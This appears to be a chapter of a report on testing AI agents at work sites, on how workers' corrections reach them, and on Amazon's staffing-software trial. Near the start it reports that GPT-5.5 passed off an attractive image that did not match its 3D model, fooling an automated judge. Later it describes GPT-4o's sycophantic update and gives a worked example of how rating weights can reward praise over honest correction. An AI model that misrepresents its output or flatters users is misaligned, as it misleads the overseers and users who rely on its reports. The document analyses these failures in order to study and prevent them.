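An automated judge would be cheaper than human evaluators, but it can miss the same things the agent misses. The Center for AI Safety built one and set its threshold to match human verdicts on older AI models. For GPT-5.5, it gave a success rate of 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators gave 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not resemble its 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge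 ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may help a company choose between two agents, but it is a poor way to decide whether either is good enough. At a loading bay, it would also lack the local facts that the agent lacks.

Workers have biases too. A packer who fears for her job may be harsh on any plan she recognises as the agent's, and hiding the labels only partly prevents this. Where possible, somebody should check the disputed fact. If the agent would have used bay 2 and the packer says the gate there was stuck, a colleague can try it.

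### How many cases a rare constraint needs

If a constraint affects a share p of jobs, the chance that n randomly chosen jobs include at least one affected job is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the number of jobs needed for a 95 per cent chance.

| How often the constraint matters | Jobs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 job in 10 | 29 |
| 1 job in 20 | 59 |
| 1 job in 100 | 299 |
| 1 job in 1,000 | 2,995 |

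For rare constraints, the number is close to 3/p. If the agent makes the mistake on only half of the affected jobs, a test needs about twice as many jobs to show a failure. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets through 300 jobs without a failure could still fail on nearly one job in a hundred.

The formula assumes that jobs are independent, but jobs at a loading bay are not, because those on the same morning share the same weather. Forty lorries on one dry morning therefore count as only one test of how the agent handles the weather. If one morning in ten follows heavy rain, the company needs to test the agent on 29 mornings rather than on 29 lorries, and a trial held in a dry June may not include any mornings after heavy rain.

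Staff can write a test case about a wet morning in any weather, so they don't have to wait for one to occur. An agent may give different answers to the same case, so staff need to run each case several times. If the agent fails a case 30 per cent of the time, nine runs give a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

But staff can build cases only for constraints that somebody has mentioned or noticed. Comparing the observer's list with the workers' gives a rough idea of how many are missing, much as biologists estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose workers mention 20 exceptions in interviews, the observer notices 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The workers mentioned 10 of the observer's 15, or two thirds. If they mentioned two thirds of all the exceptions, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still unknown. The true number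 is probably higher, because the workers and the observer are both likely to miss rare exceptions.

### What a site test costs

Judging can easily become the largest expense. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index averaged 11.4 minutes per judgment. At that rate, two workers who each judged all 300 jobs in a trial would need 114 hours in total. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, they would need 1,090 hours. A company can save most of this time by having workers judge only the jobs on which the agent and the shift disagreed, plus a random sample of the others in case both were wrong.

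For a small warehouse, the work might look like this:

- 40 hours for one observer to watch five shifts
- 24 hours for one-hour interviews with 12 workers, counting both people's time
- 20 hours to write 60 cases
- 20 hours for two workers to judge 60 plans at ten minutes each

At 40 euros an hour, these 104 hours cost 4,160 euros, plus the cost of running the agent. If each mistake at the gate costs 600 euros, the test pays for itself by preventing seven. Repeating the test costs less because the company needs new cases only for what has changed. A site with few jobs or cheap mistakes may do better to skip the full test and have someone approve each of the agent's decisions for the first month.

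Running the agent alongside staff also can't show what happens once its decisions take effect. If the café agent in Stockholm had run without placing real orders, no surplus would have piled up for a barista to notice, and each order might have looked reasonable by itself. Somebody would have had to add up a month of proposed orders to find the 6,000 napkins.

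## How corrections from the site reach the agent, or fail to

However well a company tests an agent, workers will find more mistakes once it is in use. Suppose the warehouse agent sends a lorry to bay 2 after a wet night, and the packer messages it: "Gate stuck, use bay 1." Her correction could change where this lorry goes, where lorries at this warehouse go next winter, or how the general model behaves for every company that uses it.

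### One correction, three loops

The correction works almost at once. The message enters the agent's context window, the agent assigns bay 1, and the packer can see whether the lorry turns up there. Nobody else checks the correction, and it lasts only until the task ends.

The correction will help next winter only if it reaches the site memory. Somebody must turn "gate stuck" into a rule about when the gate sticks and what to do. The agent can draft the rule, but the packer or the shift lead has to supply the cause, because the packer's message didn't mention rain. This may take an hour on a quiet day, and in a busy week it may not get done.

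The general model would change only if the warehouse company shared the conversation with the model's developer and the developer's staff, who have never seen the gate, picked it out for training. A fitter could also repair the gate before the next update. Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, or about one every ten weeks.

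| Loop | Who sends what | Likely delay | Who checks it | Where it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the task | The packer sends the agent a message | Seconds | The packer, by watching the lorry | The task ends and nothing stores the message |
| Site memory | The packer or the agent sends the shift lead a draft rule | An hour to several weeks | The shift lead | Nobody writes the rule, or the agent doesn't find it later |
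| Training of the general model | The company sends the developer conversations, edits or ratings | Weeks to months | The developer's staff and filtering programs | The company doesn't share it, or other sites' data outweigh it |

### What the records leave out

Many corrections never reach the agent because workers fix the error themselves. The packer can wave the driver over to bay 1 without telling the agent. If the early shift fixes 45 of 50 bad assignments without reporting them, the log contains only five errors, and a manager who reads it will think the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does.

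Software developers do this kind of repair too. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, interviewed Dina, an Amazon developer who used to write code and now mostly fixes what the company's AI tool gets wrong. She either corrects the tool's code or reverts all its changes and starts again. Version-control software normally keeps both the faulty code and the repair, so a developer's corrections are easier to recover than a packer's. A warehouse could recover some corrections by comparing each planned bay with the one where the lorry unloaded.

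That comparison would show that the packer changed the bay, but not why. Developers can train a model on such changes by pairing the agent's version with the worker's and making the worker's version more probable. An edit is more useful than a thumbs-down because it contains a better answer. But a model trained on twenty changes from "bay 2" to "bay 1" may learn to prefer bay 1 even in dry weather. The book-recommending agents had similar trouble with unexplained rejections. A worker could give the reason by tapping an option on a short list, such as "bay unusable", "goods have moved" or "driver asked", or by speaking a sentence when none fits.

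Even when a correction includes a reason, the records show only the result of the action somebody took. Once the lorry has gone to bay 1, nobody learns whether the gate of bay 2 would have opened. If a fitter has repaired the gate but everyone still avoids it, the records won't show that the rule is out of date. A colleague can walk over and try the gate. A manager who refuses to move five people to another part of a building can't check so easily what the move would have done, and this became a matter of dispute at Amazon.

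### Amazon's staffing trial

In June and July 2026, Business Insider used internal planning documents and Slack messages to report that Amazon was testing software to decide where warehouse staff should work. One system, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed places to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The planning documents projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million, or about $28 per hour saved. Amazon said the figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

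IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news account of the July report, describes two companion systems. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station automatically records when people in support roles sign in. Amazon planned to extend the systems to dozens of fulfilment and sorting centres in North America.

Some warehouse managers kept ignoring the software's recommendations and asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. They said the software recommended fewer staff in response to a brief dip in parcels and moved people away from areas with urgent work. One manager asked whether it understood that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under 5 foot and under 100 pounds.

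Other complaints were about faults an engineer could confirm without local knowledge. Some workers couldn't receive new tasks while the systems synchronised. Managers couldn't reassign people who had nothing to do. One manager reported that automatic staffing changes left parcels circulating in the building instead of going through the first time.

Some managers also wanted to keep extra people to protect their own area's productivity. IT之家 reports that Amazon's documents described overstaffing, exploited loopholes and hours that managers had hidden by editing time records. It is hard to tell from outside whether a manager who keeps five extra people is hoarding them or has heard that three lorries are about to arrive.

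Soon after Amazon first tested enforcing the software's staffing controls whether or not managers agreed, one manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to pause it. If the company recorded only the time of the request and the change of setting, it lost the manager's explanation, which the engineers could have learned from.

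The internal documents instead argued that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They also argued that Amazon couldn't really measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforced the recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon planned to track manual changes more closely and to limit how far managers could depart from the software. One of its measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual interventions in staffing.

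Amazon replied that the report's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a few US sites to give managers better information, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that it would use test results and employees' feedback to improve the software before any wider launch. It also said that the quotations came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot, and that the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect constructive criticism.

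That last point is a good reason not to estimate the software's error rate from the messages, since people rarely use such a channel to report success. But it doesn't settle what Amazon intended, because a company can leave final decisions with managers during a pilot and still plan to take them away later. The planning document and the spokesperson's statement may each have been accurate when written.

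### The case for enforcement and the case against it

Amazon had tried something similar before with AutoFlow, a program that recommends how many people each warehouse station needs. According to a 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek report, Amazon began flying warehouse staff to Seattle in about 2014 to help build it. The staff worked out these numbers in spreadsheets, and engineers automated their methods. An early version recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

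In spring 2019, executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its advice every 15 minutes. The managers could step in if they saw something go wrong but were mostly told not to. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, described the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team would have done better than the software. At first, AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. According to the article, it improved over time.

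This is some evidence for enforcement, because the engineers could see what their advice led to. But the article gives no figures, and AutoFlow may have improved for other reasons. Seven years later, managers made the same complaint about a different system, Full Facility Load Balancing, saying that it overreacted to brief changes. The lesson may not have carried over, or the problem may be harder at three-minute intervals than at fifteen.

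A better argument for enforcement is that managers don't reject recommendations at random. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations. Managers follow 80, of which 72 work out well, and reject 20. The company can't tell whether the software is right 72 per cent of the time, as it would be if all the rejected recommendations would have failed, 92 per cent, if they would all have worked, or somewhere in between. The software also covers the whole building, whereas a manager may see only one department and protect it at the others' expense. In several of the override experiments, people's decisions did more harm than good on average.

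Still, Amazon's argument about measurement goes too far. The company can check some of the software's predictions without forcing managers to follow its recommendations. If the software predicts 4,000 parcels in the next hour, someone can count them, whatever the managers did with their staff. Amazon needs managers to follow the recommendations only to measure the effect of moving people. And if managers had to follow every recommendation, Amazon couldn't compare the results with what the managers' own choices would have produced.

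Enforcement could also cut off the explanations, because managers who can't change anything have little reason to report that three lorries are on their way. A target of fewer interventions makes this worse, since a company can meet it by improving the advice or by disabling the button, and the number of interventions doesn't show which it did. Meanwhile, bad recommendations leave workers walking back and forth across the building, and managers still have to answer for late parcels.

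### A trial that keeps the reasons

A company could settle much of this by enforcing a random sample of the rejected recommendations. In the example above, suppose it enforced 10 of the 20 and four worked out well. It would estimate that eight of the 20 would have worked, which puts the software's overall accuracy at 80 per cent. Ten cases are far too few for a firm conclusion, but a large warehouse would soon have hundreds.

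Moving one person affects neighbouring areas and the next hour's work, so it would be better to draw lots for whole shifts:

1. Before each shift, a random draw decides who prevails when a manager and the software disagree.
2. In both kinds of shift, a manager who disagrees records the alternative and the reason, in a few seconds.
3. Anyone can stop the system for safety. The shift still counts in the group it was drawn for, so nobody can improve a group's results by removing its worst days.
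4. The company compares parcels sent on time per hour worked, parcels that went round again, injuries, and how often people had to move. It takes hours from door records, because managers can edit the time sheets.
5. It then compares results by reason, for example for all disagreements about a brief dip in volume.

Suppose output per hour varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the company wants to detect a difference of 2 per cent. A common rule of thumb gives 16 × (10/2)² = 400 shifts in each group. Ten warehouses with two shifts a day would produce the 800 shifts needed for two groups in 40 days. Comparing individual reasons would take longer, because each accounts for only some of the disagreements.

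Managers might turn out to be right about brief dips and wrong about how many people their own area needs. Amazon could then make the software wait longer before it reacts to a dip, and enforce its limits on extra staff. It wouldn't have arrived at that combination by enforcing everything or by letting managers do as they liked. Managers would need to know beforehand that the company wouldn't use their recorded reasons to appraise them, or they would record whatever looked safest.

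### How delivery records turn into judgements about couriers

Food delivery shows what happens when people expect others to judge them by incomplete records. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who use Chinese delivery platforms. Customers see a courier's position as a dot on a map, with an estimated arrival time and a list of completed stages. When the dot stops, many conclude that the courier is idling or has fitted in another order. But the courier may be waiting for the kitchen or a lift, or moving through an area with no signal.

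The customers are sometimes right. One courier said that some colleagues take on too many orders and ride winding routes as a result. But the map looks the same whether the customer is right or wrong, and a complaint can cost the courier money.

Couriers therefore manage how they look on the map. One knows faster shortcuts but often keeps to the platform's route, because the shortcuts pass through places where the dot would vanish. Another will "move a bit" while waiting near an address. A third sometimes delivers an order first, even if it is further away, because its status looks likely to cause a complaint.

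An agent that learned from these traces would mistake the longer route for the one couriers prefer. A courier who could have corrected the platform's map is instead supplying data that seem to confirm it. Counting overrides in warehouse managers' appraisals could have the same effect. Managers would accept more bad plans on screen and fix more of them by word of mouth.

Meng and colleagues propose giving couriers a button to report difficulties such as a closed road or a slow restaurant. If another courier's trace nearby showed the same problem, the platform would mark the report as verified and tell the customer. They acknowledge that couriers could agree to back each other's reports, that a courier with no colleagues nearby could never get one verified, and that an unverified report might look more suspicious than none. They haven't tested the button, and 40 interviews on Chinese platforms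 can't show how often couriers change their routes. But the interviews do show that the distortion happens, which is enough to make unexplained traces doubtful as training data.

### Ratings that rewarded agreement

Ratings are the easiest correction to collect from millions of users, but in April 2025 they helped make a model worse. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

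To update such a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good responses. It then scores the model's own responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It still considered the ratings useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

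User ratings are a useful training signal, but giving them too much weight can teach an agent to praise a bad plan instead of correcting it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shift lead proposes a plan that will fail. A reply that points out the problem scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a reply that praises the plan scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.8 − 0.4w for the honest reply and 0.5 + 0.4w for the praise. The honest reply wins as long as w is below 0.375. Above that, training favours praise, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

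*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before launch, but that good results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, persuaded OpenAI to release it. The testers had been asked to check tone and style, but nobody had asked them to check for flattery. Their impression was also hard to put into a number, while the ratings were already numerical. The testers were in much the same position as a packer who senses that a gate is about to jam but can only tick "yes" or "no".

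*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback would presumably have misled the agent at the snack shop in Anthropic's office too, since customers would have given it a thumbs-up for every discount. At a work site, feedback can also come too early. If the shift lead rates a loading plan at six o'clock and the lorry reaches the stuck gate at seven, the rating measures only how good the plan looked. The company using the agent should ask again after the lorry has left, or use the unloading time instead.

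### A rule that holds at three sites in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 warehouses use the same model, and bay 2 is the nearest bay to the cold store in each. The gate of bay 2 sticks on 40 per cent of wet mornings at three of the warehouses and never at the others. In records pooled without identifying the site, the rate is 0.12 per cent. A model trained on those records will keep choosing bay 2, which is right for 997 sites, and the corrections from the other three will not change its choice.

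The opposite error can happen if the developer trains mainly on corrections. Staff at sites where bay 2 works have no reason to write in. If staff at the three sites send 60 corrections, and those at all the others send 40 examples in which bay 2 was fine, 60 per cent of the training examples favour avoiding bay 2. If using bay 1 takes two minutes longer and a stuck gate causes a twenty-minute delay, avoiding bay 2 everywhere for one wet-morning lorry per site would waste 1,994 minutes at the other 997 sites and save an average of 18 at the three.

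Statisticians have a standard compromise, called partial pooling. Let n be the number of wet mornings on record at one site, s the number on which the gate stuck, and m the average rate across all sites. The estimate for the site is

(s + km) / (n + k),

where k sets how many mornings' worth of evidence the general average counts for. The more sites differ, the smaller k should be. With k = 5 and no local records, the estimate is 0.12 per cent. Once the gate has stuck on four of ten wet mornings, it rises to about 27 per cent, and the other 999 sites hardly affect it.

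A company can use this estimate without retraining a model by keeping the local figures in site memory, where the shift lead can delete them after a repair. Training a separate copy of the model for each site would make them harder to inspect and remove.

Pooling corrections is more useful when they include the cause of the problem. "Bay 2" refers to a different door at each warehouse, so a correction that gives only the name doesn't help at other sites. But suppose the three reports all mention a gate that runs in a floor track, and only twelve of the thousand sites have one. The developer could then train the model to ask about drainage wherever it finds such a gate, without changing how it behaves at the other 988 sites.

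### Who may change what the agent does

The agent should sometimes refuse a correction that reaches it, as in the question about Henry and Henrietta. The manager may well have been right about who was faster, but if the software learned to assign work by age and size, Amazon could face discrimination claims, and a strong worker would get the hardest tasks every day. Assigning work by recorded speed at each task would be fairer, though it might still give Henry more than his share.

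The authority to make a correction should therefore depend on how widely the correction applies and whom it affects, as well as on who knows the facts.

| Proposed correction | Who should be able to accept it | What should limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Send this lorry to bay 1 | The packer | It lapses when the lorry leaves |
| Avoid bay 2 after heavy rain | The shift lead | Somebody tries the gate, and again after any repair |
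| Leave heavy pallets for the late shift | The leads of both shifts | The late shift can object before it takes effect |
| Skip the compliance review for one supplier | The compliance department | The supplier and the site can't approve it themselves |
| Plan routes that leave drivers no legal rest break | Nobody in the company | The law |

The pallet example shows why local knowledge isn't enough. The early shift may know that moving the pallets is slow, but its correction would improve its own figures by passing the work to people who weren't there when the rule was written. An agent that received the correction couldn't tell this unless the correction named the people it affected.

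Some corrections will be mistaken, and a few will be malicious. A second opinion helps against mistakes if it is independent. Two people who are each wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both be wrong about one time in a hundred. If both heard the same rumour, the figure stays at one in ten. A second opinion helps less against malice, because people can collude, as the couriers might. A record of who proposed and approved each rule would discourage false entries and make it possible to remove everything from a bad source. It could also discourage a packer who is right but unsure of her facts from submitting a correction.

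Managers can also misuse their authority, for example by deleting a warning about a weak patch of floor to speed up loading. Workers therefore need a way to challenge a deletion with someone outside the chain of command that gains from it, such as a safety representative. If the warning is about a risk of injury, the agent should keep following it until that person decides.

The packer should also hear what happened to her correction. If the shift lead rejects it because the gate got a new track in May, he or she can tell the packer in one line that bay 2 works, so she can stop sending lorries away from it.
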